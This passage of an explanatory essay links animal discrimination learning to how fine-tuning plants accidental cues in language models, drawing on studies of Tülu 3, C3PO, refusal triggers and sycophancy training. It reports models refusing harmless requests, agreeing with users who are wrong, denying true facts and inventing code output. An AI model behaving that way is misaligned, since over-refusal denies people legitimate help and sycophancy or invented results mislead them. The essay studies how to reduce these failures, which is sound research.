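| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 52 | 12 | 28 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 39 | 91 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 9 | 39 | 32 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 23 | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 | 13 | 12 | 88 | 12 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100 | 13 | 60 | 4 | 24 |
| Tülu 3 | 97 | 85 | 100 | 47 | 13 |

The search discards prompts that get good replies and generates new ones similar to those that got bad replies, so its scores don't measure how often a model misbehaves in everyday use. A score of 100 means only that the search ended with 75 bad refusals, and the model may still answer nearly all harmless requests. A low score is also ambiguous. Murray and colleagues say the low scores for mathematics could mean that models rarely use mathematics in the wrong context, or that the search was less effective at finding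 such cases.

To check whether the failures were flukes, the researchers reworded each of the 45 best prompts from a search in 20 ways and sampled 100 replies to each version. Except in mathematics, the average failure rate was generally in the tens of percent, only slightly lower than with the original wording. The failures were much rarer and harder to reproduce when the researchers added the system prompts that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. People who use Claude through Anthropic's apps would therefore probably see fewer failures than developers who send prompts without a system prompt.

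### Tracing a behavior to its data

The search can show that a certain kind of prompt brings out a behavior, but not where the model learned the connection. The companies behind the leading models don't publish their training data, so Murray and colleagues used Tülu 3, whose roughly 940,000 demonstrations are public. Their second tool, TURF, has a language model write ten short descriptions of each training prompt and ten of each reply. TURF then groups similar prompt descriptions into 25,000 clusters, so that "informal tone" and "casual register" count as the same feature.

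Given a misplaced reply, the tool identifies the feature that makes the reply wrong, such as containing a lot of code. It then finds the 1,000 most similar reply descriptions in the training data and counts how often each feature appears in their prompts. The suspected cue is the feature of the user's prompt with the highest count.

Tülu 3 sometimes wrote code nobody had requested when a prompt used formal vocabulary. The tool matched this behavior to formal prompts in the training data, with a count of 831 out of 1,000. The word "elucidate", for example, appears about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of those uses come from a single collection of coding problems. But a high count doesn't prove that a feature caused the behavior. The tool doesn't adjust for how common each feature is, so a feature shared by most prompts could also score highly.

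The formal words gained some control even though an actual request for code predicts code better than they do, so relative validity might have been expected to prevent this. The reason may be that the same formal words keep recurring, while people ask for code in many different ways that a model has to learn are all requests for code. The study doesn't test that explanation.

Another accidental cue was LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas. One of Tülu 3's mathematics training collections has LaTeX in 23% of its prompts, compared with 0.07% in the others. In that collection, 65% of the replies use sympy, a Python library for algebra. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so it may invent the output when it imitates these replies. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to questions from another set of mathematics problems without changing their meaning, the model's use of sympy rose by 50% and its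 accuracy fell, because the invented results were often wrong.

This habit survived a later stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems. Preference optimization and reinforcement learning sometimes strengthened and sometimes weakened the effects of other accidental cues the researchers examined, but generally didn't remove them. The versions of Tülu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights were trained on the same demonstrations, and all three learned the accidental cues that the researchers compared across sizes.

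A test with a second model strengthens the case that the training data is the cause. Tülu 3's training includes fact-extraction tasks that use headings such as "Context:" and have one-word answers. Murray and colleagues rewrote 1,500 reasoning questions in that style, without asking for short answers. Tülu 3's replies became 70% shorter and its accuracy fell by 14%, while the results for Qwen2-7B, a model from another developer, barely changed.

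### The inventions experiment

The strongest evidence comes from changing the training data and retraining the model. Tülu 3's data includes about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back against users. About 250 of these concern inventions that never happened. In one, the user asks when James Watt invented the airplane, and the reply is that he did not. After training, the model also denied real inventions. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it answered that he did not.

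The trainers meant the false claim to be the cue for denial, but every such claim came in a question of the form "When did this person invent that?" The form of the question became a cue for denial too, just as the box and the lit key became cues in the pigeon's training.

Murray and colleagues trained a series of models, varying the number of these false-invention examples and the number of examples in which the model accepted a true invention. The models denied true inventions less often when they were trained on fewer false-invention examples or more true-invention examples. All the models still rejected more than 90% of false inventions, so correcting the error didn't require giving up the behavior the trainers wanted.

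Removing examples takes away the data from which the model learned the wrong lesson. Adding examples in which the model accepts true inventions is closer to discrimination training, because the same form of question then also appears where denial is wrong. A trainer who needs the original examples to teach the behavior can keep them and add these.

Models trained without the other push-back examples denied fewer true inventions, which suggests that the whole collection had made Tülu 3 more inclined to contradict. A developer who checked only the 250 invention questions would have missed part of the cause.

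The learned behavior also depended on the question coming first in the conversation. The model denied true inventions less often when other exchanges came before the question, even when those exchanges were examples of denial.

A simpler experiment shows how closely a model can follow an accidental pattern. Tülu 3 often ends its solutions to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct". More than 100,000 training examples have this pattern, and 93% of the replies to such problems include the phrase. When Murray and colleagues removed the phrase from all the demonstrations, the trained model never used it. When they mixed examples with and without it, how often the model used it depended on the mixture.

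### Why reward leaves the choice of cue open

The inventions experiment has a simple form under the Rescorla–Wagner rule. Let F be the strength with which a false claim brings out a denial, and Q the strength of the question's form. If every training example has both features and calls for a denial, training is complete as soon as

F + Q = 1

This is true if F is 1 and Q is 0, if F is 0 and Q is 1, or if both are 0.5. Each solution fits the training data perfectly and earns the same reward, but they lead to different responses to a true claim in the same form, which the model denies with strength Q, anywhere from 0 to 1. As with the pigeon's cues, the split depends on how salient each feature is, which trainers usually don't know.

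Developers can change which cue takes control by varying the feature that should not matter. Suppose they ask about false inventions using n different question forms, each equally often. The falsehood then gains strength on every example, while each form gains strength on only one example in n. If all the features are equally salient, the falsehood ends up n times as strong as any one form. The strengths of the falsehood and any one form must still add up to 1, so each form keeps a strength of 1/(n + 1). If the forms are three times as salient as the falsehood, each keeps 3/(n + 3).

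| Question forms in training | Denial of a true claim, equal salience | Denial of a true claim, forms three times as salient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 19 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

In a real model, different forms would share some features and the benefit would be smaller, but the calculation shows why the relevant feature should stay constant while the others change. Vila and Monroy got results consistent with this in a small study of people. Students had to escape from a virtual Maya temple by finding a hidden exit in the corner of a triangle, next to a colored symbol. When the researchers later showed the triangle and the symbol separately, the symbol had more control over where the students searched. When they varied the symbol's color in a second experiment, the triangle gained more control instead.

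The irrelevant features should also be unrelated to the right answer, and merely weakening the relationship may not be enough. *Focused and distributed* (Castro, Albrecht-Buehler and Wasserman, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which pigeons sorted pictures into two categories. When one kind of feature always indicated the category and the others were unrelated to it, the birds increasingly directed their pecks at the useful features as they learned. In a different experiment, one feature indicated the category perfectly and six others indicated it imperfectly. A model fitted to the birds' choices suggested that they had spread their attention over several features. Focusing on the perfect feature would have earned them little extra reward, because several imperfect features together can identify a category just as well.

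For fine-tuning, this means checking for connections across the whole data set. A coding collection with only good answers could still teach a model to respond to "elucidate" with code if the word rarely appears in the other collections. Trainers could reword some coding prompts in plain language and use formal words in requests for essays or advice. They could also add LaTeX to problems whose solutions don't use sympy. A system prompt that never changes during training can also become an accidental cue.

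Varying the examples doesn't help with features they all share. If the model only ever denies something in answer to questions about inventions, rephrasing those questions won't reduce how much the topic controls the denials. To reduce it, trainers need examples on the same topic that call for a different reply, such as the ones in which the model accepts a true claim about an invention.

Varying a feature also teaches the model to ignore it, so trainers need to decide beforehand which features should matter. If they want a chatbot to joke only with users who joke first, they shouldn't diversify the joking examples by varying the user's tone, because that would weaken the cue they want the model to follow.

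## Contrast examples in fine-tuning data

The neuroscientist who compared fine-tuning with animal training advises keeping a trained response from spreading by rewarding a different response to the most similar wrong cue. This has to happen early, because a dog that has thoroughly learned to sit at any command also sits when told to come, and the trainer never gets a chance to reward it for coming.

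The counterpart in fine-tuning is the contrast example, which resembles the examples where the behavior belongs but shows the model doing something else. If trainers reward jokes in wedding speeches, a contrast example could pair a request for a memorial speech with a serious reply. The advice about timing applies mainly to reinforcement learning, because it can reward only what the model samples. If every sampled speech contains a joke, there is no serious speech to reward, whereas a demonstration can supply a serious speech.

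Trainers also have to decide how similar the contrast examples should be to the examples that show the behavior. Jenkins and Harrison's pigeons pecked at a much narrower range of tones when the unrewarded stimulus (S−) was a neighboring tone than when it was silence. If language models learn in the same way, a memorial speech without jokes should do more to keep jokes in their intended context than a tax answer without jokes.

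### Contrasts from one sentence of feedback

Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, describe an early method called C3PO, which turns one sentence of feedback into a training set that includes contrast examples. In one case, the feedback tells the model to answer specific Python questions with code alone and no explanation. C3PO then works as follows:

1. GPT-4 lists categories of request that are slightly broader than the feedback, such as data structures in various languages.
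2. For each category, GPT-4 writes in-scope prompts, where the feedback applies ("Write a basic Queue class in Python"), and near-scope prompts, which look related but where it doesn't apply ("Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?").
3. An existing collection of general prompts supplies out-of-scope prompts, such as a question about when the Haitian revolution began.
4. The model that will receive the training answers every prompt. For the in-scope prompts, it also revises its answer to follow the feedback.

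Training minimizes the sum

L = L_DPO(in-scope) + λ₁ L_SFT(out-of-scope) + λ₂ L_SFT(near-scope)

The first term is the DPO loss, with the revised answer as the better reply and the original answer as the worse one. The other two terms, weighted by λ₁ and λ₂, are supervised losses on the model's original answers, so they train it to keep answering those prompts as before.

The first term pushes hard. Let π⁻ be the original model and π⁺ the same model when it has instructions to revise. Stephan and colleagues show that DPO on such pairs has its optimum at

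π*(y | x) ∝ π⁻(y | x) × [π⁺(y | x) / π⁻(y | x)]^(1/β)

They set β to 0.1, which makes the exponent 10. If revising multiplies the odds of a bare code snippet by 1.5, the optimum multiplies them by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. One pass through the data won't reach that optimum, but it moves the model toward it. Without the other two terms, nothing in the loss counteracts the same change on other prompts.

The researchers tested C3PO on Mistral-7B with 100 pieces of feedback, half written by them and half by GPT-4. For each test prompt, a simple rule or GPT-4 compared the new reply with the original model's and scored how much better it followed the feedback, from −1 to 1. The in-scope score in the table averages these scores, so higher is better. The score for other prompts averages the size of the change in either direction, so lower is better. The overall score is the average of the in-scope score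 and 1 minus the score for other prompts.

| Method | In-scope | Other prompts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| The same, reasoning first about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Supervised training on revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| The same, with contrast examples | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| DPO on in-scope prompts | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
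| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.71 |

Adding contrast examples reduced how much replies changed on prompts where the feedback didn't apply, by half under supervised training and by more than two thirds under DPO. Where the feedback did apply, supervised models followed it less well with contrast examples. DPO models followed it better, perhaps because DPO without contrast examples had made replies worse in general. The scores for prompts where the feedback didn't apply probably overstate the spillover somewhat, because they also include random differences between two replies.

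In a search over settings for C3PO, Stephan and colleagues found it crucial to include both kinds of contrast example, keeping λ₁ and λ₂ above zero. The exact weight on distant prompts mattered little, but raising the weight on near-scope prompts above 0.1 drastically reduced use of the feedback in scope and barely reduced the spread any further. The first-order formula for a training step suggests a reason. Answers to near-scope and in-scope prompts probably depend on the model's parameters in similar ways, so a step that preserves the old answer to a near-scope prompt also pulls the model back toward its old answers in scope. This makes close contrast examples effective at limiting the spread, but harmful to the intended behavior if trainers overdo them.

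### Harmless requests built from harmful ones

Refusal allows a more direct test of distance, because researchers can remove the harmful part of a request and keep the rest. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) start with a request for the steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents from an office. They edit it to ask how to open the cabinet and retrieve the documents legally and securely. They call the harmless content that remains a refusal trigger, because training on the harmful request pairs everything in that request with a refusal, including the cabinet, the office and the words "explain the steps".

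GPT-4o wrote a trigger for each harmful training request, then reworded it at three levels of increasing distance from the original. Level 1 changes only the wording. Level 2 may drop one element, and level 3 may drop any number, leaving requests such as "Discuss how to safely obtain documents from an office environment." The researchers fine-tuned a Llama 3 model that had already been modified to remove its tendency to refuse. Before fine-tuning, it refused about 4% of the triggers. After training on refusals alone, it refused all the triggers and 96% of the level 3 versions. When harmless examples carried 80% of the weight in the loss, it refused 71% of both the triggers and the level 1 versions, 64% of the level 2 versions and 45% of the level 3 versions. This decline resembles a pigeon's generalization gradient, although the levels only rank the distances.

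The main experiment compared two sets of harmless training examples. One had about 22,000 requests from Alpaca, a general collection, and the other had only 248 examples built from the triggers. The researchers tested the models on several benchmarks, including JailbreakBench, which has harmful and harmless requests in the same format. The table shows how often each model refused each kind, with the difference between the two rates in the last column.

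| Model and training | Harmless training data | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, supervised | Alpaca | 100% | 96% | 4 |
| Llama 3, supervised | Triggers | 97% | 56% | 41 |
| Qwen2.5, supervised | Alpaca | 100% | 90% | 10 |
| Qwen2.5, supervised | Triggers | 99% | 75% | 24 |
| Llama 3, reinforcement learning | Alpaca | 100% | 67% | 33 |
| Llama 3, reinforcement learning | Triggers | 95% | 18% | 77 |

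In all three comparisons, models trained on the small, close set separated harmful from harmless requests much better than models trained on the large, distant one. They refused fewer requests of both kinds, but the drop was far larger for harmless requests.

These sets differ in size and content as well as distance, so Xue and colleagues also trained the Llama 3 model on the level 2 and level 3 rewordings instead of the original triggers. They tested refusals on Koala, a collection of ordinary chat requests, and counted how many harmful requests from SorryBench the model failed to refuse.

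| Harmless training data | Koala requests refused | Harmful requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers | 21% | 8% |
| Level 2 rewordings | 55% | 3% |
| Level 3 rewordings | 60% | 4% |
| Alpaca | 57% | 1% |

This is the nearest equivalent to moving a pigeon's S− from a neighboring tone toward silence, and the result is similar. Most of the benefit disappeared by level 2, where the contrast examples did barely better than Alpaca. The researchers tested only one model, and they detected refusals by keyword, which can miss refusals that are worded unusually.

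The Rescorla–Wagner rule offers an explanation. A harmful request has a harmful aim, some harmless particulars such as the filing cabinet, and features common to most requests. Training on refusals alone divides the strength of refusal among all three. A generic S− contains only the common features, so it removes their strength, but the aim and the particulars can still produce refusals. A trigger contains everything except the harmful aim, so training the model to answer it weakens both the particulars and the common features. Triggers can therefore also reduce the refusals that a generic S− would reduce, which may be why 248 of them reduced refusals even of requests that had little to do with them. The supervised Llama 3 model refused 96% of grade-school mathematics problems when trained with Alpaca, compared with 1% when trained with the triggers.

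The Alpaca model in the triggers experiment refused nearly 100% of OR-Bench's hard subset, a rate so high that it casts some doubt on the comparison. Lu and colleagues trained another Llama 3 model on a similar mixture of Alpaca examples and refusals, and it still answered 59% of the alarming but harmless requests from OR-Bench. A different balance between harmful and harmless examples might have made the distant data look better, but that would not explain why the level 2 and level 3 rewordings did so much worse than the triggers themselves.

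### Pairs on both sides of a line

Some developers want a model to refuse only certain requests about a subject. A civics tutor, for example, should explain an election but decline to write propaganda about it. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, show that refusal training alone is poorly suited to this purpose. They trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation, using its own refusals as demonstrations. In one version, the model refused 85% of such requests, up from 9%. Unsafe replies on three general safety benchmarks fell from 26% to 0.1%, although the training concerned only politics. But the model also refused 74% of the harmless requests in XSTest, up from 2%, so much of the apparent safety gain came with a general increase in refusals.

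To draw a narrower boundary around refusal, the trainers used a generator to turn each harmful prompt into a harmful paraphrase that the model should refuse and a harmless prompt on the same topic that it should answer. They trained on about 5,000 of the harmless prompts, using a KL penalty as the loss. These were the prompts where they most expected refusal to spread.

On 1,539 held-out pairs, adding these examples lowered the refusal rate from 32.9% to 4.2% for the harmless requests and from 91.9% to 87.7% for the harmful ones. This widened the gap between the two rates from 59 to 84 percentage points. In other runs without such examples, refusals of the harmful requests rose as high as 49%, while runs with them ended between 3% and 8%.

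López-Ávila and colleagues also tried 5,000 general requests with helpful replies as more distant contrasts. These reduced refusals on XSTest, whose requests have little to do with politics. Replacing another source's replies with the model's own reduced XSTest refusals further, from 15.2% to 5.2% in one series and from 25.2% to 4.4% in another. A plausible reason is that borrowed replies also train the model to imitate another model's style.

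A third set, nearly 12,000 harmless requests with dangerous-sounding words, also reduced XSTest refusals. Each kind of contrast example seemed to help most with requests similar to it. The sets differed in size and construction, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of distance the way the reworded triggers do. Still, the pattern fits the pigeon experiments with distant and nearby S− cues.

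### Teaching the distinction first

Training on harmless requests that look dangerous doesn't always reduce unnecessary refusals. Lu and colleagues added 250 such requests, from XSTest, to a mixture of ordinary examples and refusals. On OR-Bench, this raised the share of harmless requests answered from 34% to 53% in the larger of two Qwen2.5 models, left it at 59% in Llama 3, and lowered it from 72% to 69% in the smaller Qwen2.5. The added requests made up about 1% of the training data and weren't edited versions of the harmful requests in it. A question about killing a Python process resembles a question about killing in general, but not necessarily the specific requests the model was trained to refuse.

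The same 250 requests had a much larger effect when the researchers used them in an earlier stage, called contrastive refinement. This stage teaches the model to represent harmful requests differently from those that only sound alarming, before it learns to refuse anything. The researchers compared the model's activations at a middle layer for the 250 alarming requests and 500 harmful ones. The loss was lower when activations were similar within each group and different between groups, and the pairs that were hardest to separate had the most influence. The researchers kept the layers above frozen, then ran ordinary refusal training on the original mixture.

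| Model | Refusal training only | With 250 contrasts added | With contrastive refinement first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% | 69% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34% | 53% | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59% | 59% | 85% |

The table shows the share of OR-Bench requests that each model answered. Safety, the share of harmful requests that got safe replies, fell by one or two percentage points in the larger models and rose by nine in the smallest. The stage also had side effects on general ability. For example, Llama 3's score on OpenBookQA, a science quiz, dropped from 45% to 39%.

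The similarity between the weight gradients of harmful requests and those of merely alarming ones also fell substantially. Contrastive refinement therefore seems to increase the distance between S+ and S− for the learner, instead of only rewarding different responses to them. Jenkins and Harrison concluded something similar about pigeons trained with two close tones. The order of the stages also follows the trainers' advice to teach the distinction before the response becomes too strong, but the experiment doesn't test that advice because no model went through contrastive refinement after refusal training.

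In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) improved a model's ability to tell dangerous requests from ones that only sound dangerous, without using closer contrasts. The model, which has 1.5 billion weights, writes out its reasoning before it answers. On harmful prompts, reinforcement learning rewarded the reasoning for considering harmful interpretations, up to a cap, and rewarded the answer for being safe. On harmless prompts, which were ordinary instructions, it rewarded helpful answers. The idea is that a model can better tell the two kinds of request apart if it works through what a request could mean.

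At first, the researchers gave the whole reply a single reward, the sum of one for the reasoning and one for the answer. Harmful reasoning kept increasing and also appeared on harmless prompts, where it made the answers less helpful, so the attempted fix itself caused spillover. Applying the reasoning reward only to the reasoning tokens and the answer reward only to the answer tokens kept the harmful reasoning in check. An animal trainer's click similarly marks which behavior earned the reward.

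The researchers combined how often the model resisted attacks and how often it answered alarming but harmless requests into one score from 0 to 1. The model scored 0.930 with separate rewards, 0.910 with the summed reward, and 0.892 with a reward for the answer only. All three versions had the same distant S−, so the differences come from how training assigned the reward. The gains are modest, and a method like this could be used together with close contrast examples.

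### Users who are right and users who are wrong

When teaching a model when to agree, the closest contrast to a user who gives a wrong answer is a user who gives the right answer to the same question in otherwise identical wording. Training on only one of these cases produces predictable errors. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses a training set in which users always answer a greatest-common-divisor problem correctly and the model confirms the answer. This also teaches the model to confirm wrong answers. Training only on users who are wrong can teach a model to reject valid corrections too.

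In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) built a balanced set of preference pairs to keep models from learning to always disagree. Each trivia question produces two pairs with the same template, in which the user states an answer and asks whether it is correct. When the user's answer is wrong, the better reply disagrees and corrects it, and when the answer is right, the better reply agrees. Only the truth of the user's answer therefore predicts the better reply, not the template, the topic or the user's confidence. Adding true inventions to Tülu 3's training data worked for the same reason.

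After DPO on 1,000 such pairs, the rate of agreement with wrong answers fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. These rates alone can't show that the balance in the data worked, because a model that disagreed with everyone would score 0%. A full test must also measure how often the model agrees with users who are right, just as the refusal experiments covered both harmful and harmless requests.

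A model can learn this contrast only if it can tell right answers from wrong ones. Pandey gives evidence that models often can, even while they agree with a mistaken user. In Gemma-2-2B, silencing a small set of attention heads (components that move information between tokens) raised sycophancy from 28% to 81% on another set of questions but barely changed the model's accuracy in judging isolated facts. The same heads respond to false statements whether or not a user believes them. When a question is outside a model's knowledge, right and wrong answers may look alike to it, and a balanced pair then requires the model to separate cues it can't tell apart. Trainers could test the model's knowledge first and use other pairs to teach it to express uncertainty.

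The balanced training changed the models' replies more than their internal signals. Pandey trained a simple classifier to detect wrong user opinions from the activations, and it worked almost as well on false statements after DPO as before. This suggests that DPO mainly changed whether the model's internal detection of an error affects its reply. Pandey suggests that such training could be fragile if a new kind of prompt restores the tendency to agree.

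### Contexts that nobody listed

One objection to contrast examples is that trainers must know in advance where a behavior will be out of place. OpenAI could hardly have written examples to keep goblins out of financial advice before anyone had noticed its models mentioning goblins.

Trainers do need to anticipate the context, though, but they don't need to predict the exact form of the misplaced behavior. A demonstration that answers a financial question in the model's usual style, without the Nerdy prompt, will contain no goblins even if its author never thought of them, as long as the reply comes from a person or model without the habit of mentioning them. Some of OpenAI's own demonstrations already contained the habit.

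Language models can also help find contexts for contrast examples. C3PO uses GPT-4 to generate categories slightly wider than the feedback, then to write prompts within each category to which the feedback doesn't apply, and finally to revise any prompt to which it does. In the worked example given to GPT-4, the feedback concerns the quality of Airbus planes, and one draft near-scope prompt asks for a story about an Airbus crash caused by poor quality. The revision changes Airbus to Boeing. Refusal triggers require even less foresight because they come directly from harmful requests already in the training data. After training, an automated search like the one Murray and colleagues used can find failures, which can then be made into new contrast examples.

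Contrast examples do not cover every context. The triggers nearly eliminated refusals of mathematics problems, even though they were not written to address them. But Llama 3 still refused 59% of OR-Bench-Hard after that training, compared with 17% before it. Close examples reduce the control of the features they contain, but a harmless request can include alarming features that none of the examples had.

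### The cost to wanted refusals

A more serious worry is that teaching a model to answer requests close to harmful ones will also make it answer harmful ones. This happened to varying degrees in the refusal experiments. With reinforcement learning, replacing Alpaca with triggers raised the share of harmful SorryBench requests that Llama 3 failed to refuse from 8% to 25%. Boundary pairs lowered the rate of wanted refusals on the held-out political prompts by about four points.

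Any method that makes a model refuse less will lose some wanted refusals, since a model that refuses everything never fails a safety test. But in the comparisons on JailbreakBench and the political pairs, the same reduction in wanted refusals came with a larger reduction in unwanted ones. The two reductions can't be weighed point for point, because a developer may reasonably accept many refusals of harmless chemistry questions to prevent one answer that helps someone make a weapon. That developer might leave out the closest contrast examples on such subjects. Lu and colleagues offer some evidence that the tradeoff isn't fixed, since models trained with contrastive refinement answered many more harmless requests and were nearly as safe.

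### Learning the pairs instead of the distinction

Contrast examples can also introduce accidental cues. If a generator writes harmful requests as blunt commands and their harmless counterparts as polite questions, a model can tell them apart by tone. Similarly, a preference pair contrasts every difference between its two replies, including any the trainers didn't intend. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a case in which seemingly benign preference data from a real training pipeline led to sycophantic agreement.

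A model trained against sycophancy can depend heavily on the wording of the user's challenge. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) measured how often Llama 2 kept to a correct answer when a user challenged it. After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers, accuracy was 36.6% with the challenge used in training and 16.7% when the user phrased the doubt differently. The paper's own method, which also rewards each reasoning step that makes the correct answer more certain, fell from 51.6% to 38.9%. Neither method used contrast examples, but training on a balanced set of them written from a single template could easily have the same weakness.

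As with other accidental cues, trainers can vary the template, tone and length on both sides of each pair. They also need test prompts from another source. The held-out political pairs came from the same kind of generator as the training pairs, so a model could do well on them by learning the generator's habits instead of the difference between explaining politics and manipulating voters. The results for refusal triggers are more convincing in this respect because GPT-4o wrote the training examples and the test requests came from separate benchmarks.

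## Peak shift and overcorrection

A close S− narrows a response, but it can also change which cue produces the strongest response. In pigeons, the peak often moves from S+ to a cue on the side away from S−, an effect called peak shift. Fine-tuning has a similar-sounding problem, in which a model trained to agree less with mistaken users starts to contradict users who are right. Both are side effects of teaching a learner to tell two things apart, but they may not have the same cause.

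### Hanson's displaced peak

Hanson published the original demonstration in 1959. Like Guttman and Kalish, he rewarded pigeons for pecking at a key lit at 550 nanometers. Four groups each also saw a different second wavelength (555, 560, 570 or 590 nanometers) at which pecking earned nothing. A control group had no S−. Hanson then tested all the birds with a range of wavelengths.

The control birds pecked most at 550. *A step to the left and a jump to the right* reports that the other groups pecked most at shorter wavelengths, and that the shift was larger when S− was closer to 550. According to Livesey and McLaren's *Discrimination and Generalization Along a Simple Dimension* (2009), the birds whose S− was 560 strongly preferred 540, which they had never seen in training, to the 550 that had earned them food. But their pecking dropped sharply at 530 and below, so they hadn't simply learned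 to peck more at shorter wavelengths.

The birds trained with an S− also pecked more at their new peak than the control birds did at 550. Later experiments found the shift with other kinds of training. Thomas and colleagues (1963) trained pigeons with one rewarded color and two unrewarded ones, and the gradient shifted and became steeper. Weiss and colleagues (1992), in *Generalization peak shift for autoshaped and operant key pecks*, also tested birds that received food after a light whether or not they pecked, and the peak shifted for these birds too.

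Researchers have since reported peak shift in goldfish, chickens, rats, horses, monkeys and people. In *A century of generalization*, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003) review research on many species and conclude that generalization follows much the same patterns throughout the animal kingdom.

### Spence's subtraction

Spence's subtraction of inhibition from excitation can explain the shift, although he proposed it in 1937, before anyone had seen the effect in a gradient like Hanson's. Suppose that excitation has a height of 100 at 550 nanometers, inhibition has a height of 60 at 570, and both fall off as Gaussian (bell-shaped) curves with a standard deviation of 20. The response at wavelength x is then

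100 × e^(−(x − 550)² / 800) − 60 × e^(−(x − 570)² / 800)

| Wavelength | Excitation | Inhibition | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 530 | 61 | 8 | 53 |
| 540 | 88 | 19 | 69 |
| 543 | 94 | 24 | 70 |
| 550 (S+) | 100 | 36 | 64 |
| 560 | 88 | 53 | 35 |
| 570 (S−) | 61 | 60 | 1 |

The peak is near 543. Excitation is almost level around its own peak, while inhibition is still falling steeply there. Moving from 550 to 543 lowers excitation by only 6 points but inhibition by 12. Much farther from S−, little inhibition is left, so another step away lowers excitation more than inhibition.

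The subtraction therefore predicts both the shift and the decline beyond it. But it predicts a peak height of 70, compared with 100 for a bird trained without an S−. Subtracting inhibition can only lower the curve, whereas Hanson's birds pecked more at the new peak than the control birds did at theirs.

### Blough's error correction

Donald Blough proposed a different account in 1975. *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules* (Lee and Livesey, 2018) explains theories of this kind in terms of overlapping elements. Each wavelength activates many elements, some strongly and others weakly, and similar wavelengths activate many of the same ones. After each trial, the animal adjusts the strengths of the active elements in proportion to its error, as in the Rescorla–Wagner rule.

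Unrewarded trials at 570 weaken the elements that 570 shares with 550. The next rewarded trial at 550 produces more food than the bird expected, so all the elements active at 550 gain strength, including those that 570 hardly activates. After many such trials, the strongest elements are on the short-wavelength side of 550. A light at 543 activates these more than 550 does, and fewer of the weakened ones.

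To compare this with Spence's account, we can keep the Gaussian curves and train until the response is exactly 100 at S+ and 0 at S−. A curve with a standard deviation of 20 falls to 0.607 of its height at a distance of 20 nanometers. If E and I are the final heights of excitation and inhibition, they must satisfy

E − 0.607 × I = 100

0.607 × E − I = 0

Solving gives an E of about 158 and an I of about 96. Their ratio is almost the same as in the first example, so the peak is again near 543, but its height is now 110. Error correction keeps restoring the response at S+ to 100, so any cue that produces a stronger response must exceed 100. The next table shows both calculations for each of Hanson's four S− wavelengths.

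| S− | Peak with fixed heights of 100 and 60 | Peak with error correction |
|---|---|---|
| 590 | 93, at 547 nm | 100, at 549 nm |
| 570 | 70, at 543 nm | 110, at 543 nm |
| 560 | 52, at 542 nm | 160, at 537 nm |
| 555 | 44, at 544 nm | 277, at 534 nm |

With error correction, a closer S− moves the peak farther, as Hanson found, and makes it higher. With fixed heights, the peak gets lower and the shift stops growing. Spence could assume that a harder discrimination builds more inhibition, which would increase the shift but lower the peak even further. The largest figures in the last column are unrealistic, because they require training the bird until it perfectly separates two nearly identical colors. Livesey and McLaren report that models combining overlap with error correction fit the gradients of trained animals very closely in a variety of experiments.

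A similar effect appears when many cues earn food. In *Effects of stimulus spacing on steady state gradients of inhibitory stimulus control*, Essock and Blough (1977) describe pigeons rewarded at a range of wavelengths but not at one S−. The birds pecked faster at rewarded wavelengths near S− than at more distant ones, although all of these wavelengths still earned rewards. Error correction may explain this. Rewards near S− have to make up for the elements weakened at S−, and the strength they add also raises responding to neighboring cues.

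### Behavioral contrast

The calculation leaves the response at S+ at 100, but animals often respond more than that. In behavioral contrast, the response to S+ increases when reward stops at another cue, even though the reward at S+ has not changed. If a pigeon pecks 50 times a minute at both red and green, and green stops producing food, it may start pecking 70 times a minute at red. Part of the extra responding in Hanson's experiment may come from contrast, which neither the subtraction nor the simple form of error correction explains.

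Contrast and peak shift often occur together, but one can appear without the other. Hawkes and colleagues (1974) trained pigeons with two colors, one of which produced food more often than the other. Even when there was no contrast, the birds responded most to a color beyond the richer one, on the side away from the poorer one. A color that is rewarded can therefore still push the peak away if it is rewarded less often than the other color.

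Fine-tuned models show little sign of behavioral contrast so far. If they behaved like Reynolds's pigeons, training them to answer harmless requests would make them refuse harmful ones more often. In the refusal experiments with close contrast examples, models usually refused harmful requests slightly less often.

### Terrace's errorless training

Herbert Terrace suspected that these side effects came from the errors animals make during discrimination training, when they respond to S− and get nothing. In 1963 he described a way to avoid most of those errors. He introduced S− early, as a dark key shown for half a second, while the red S+ lasted five seconds. Over many trials he made S− longer and brighter until it was a fully lit green key that also lasted five seconds. Birds trained this way pecked at S− about 25 times in 28 sessions, compared with more than 3,000 times for birds trained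 in the usual way.

Terrace found neither peak shift nor behavioral contrast after this training. He argued that S− becomes unpleasant only when the animal has responded to it without reward, and that this emotional reaction causes the side effects. He also expected these effects to fade after long ordinary training, once the bird had stopped making errors. In one of his experiments, the shift was present after 15 sessions and gone after 60.

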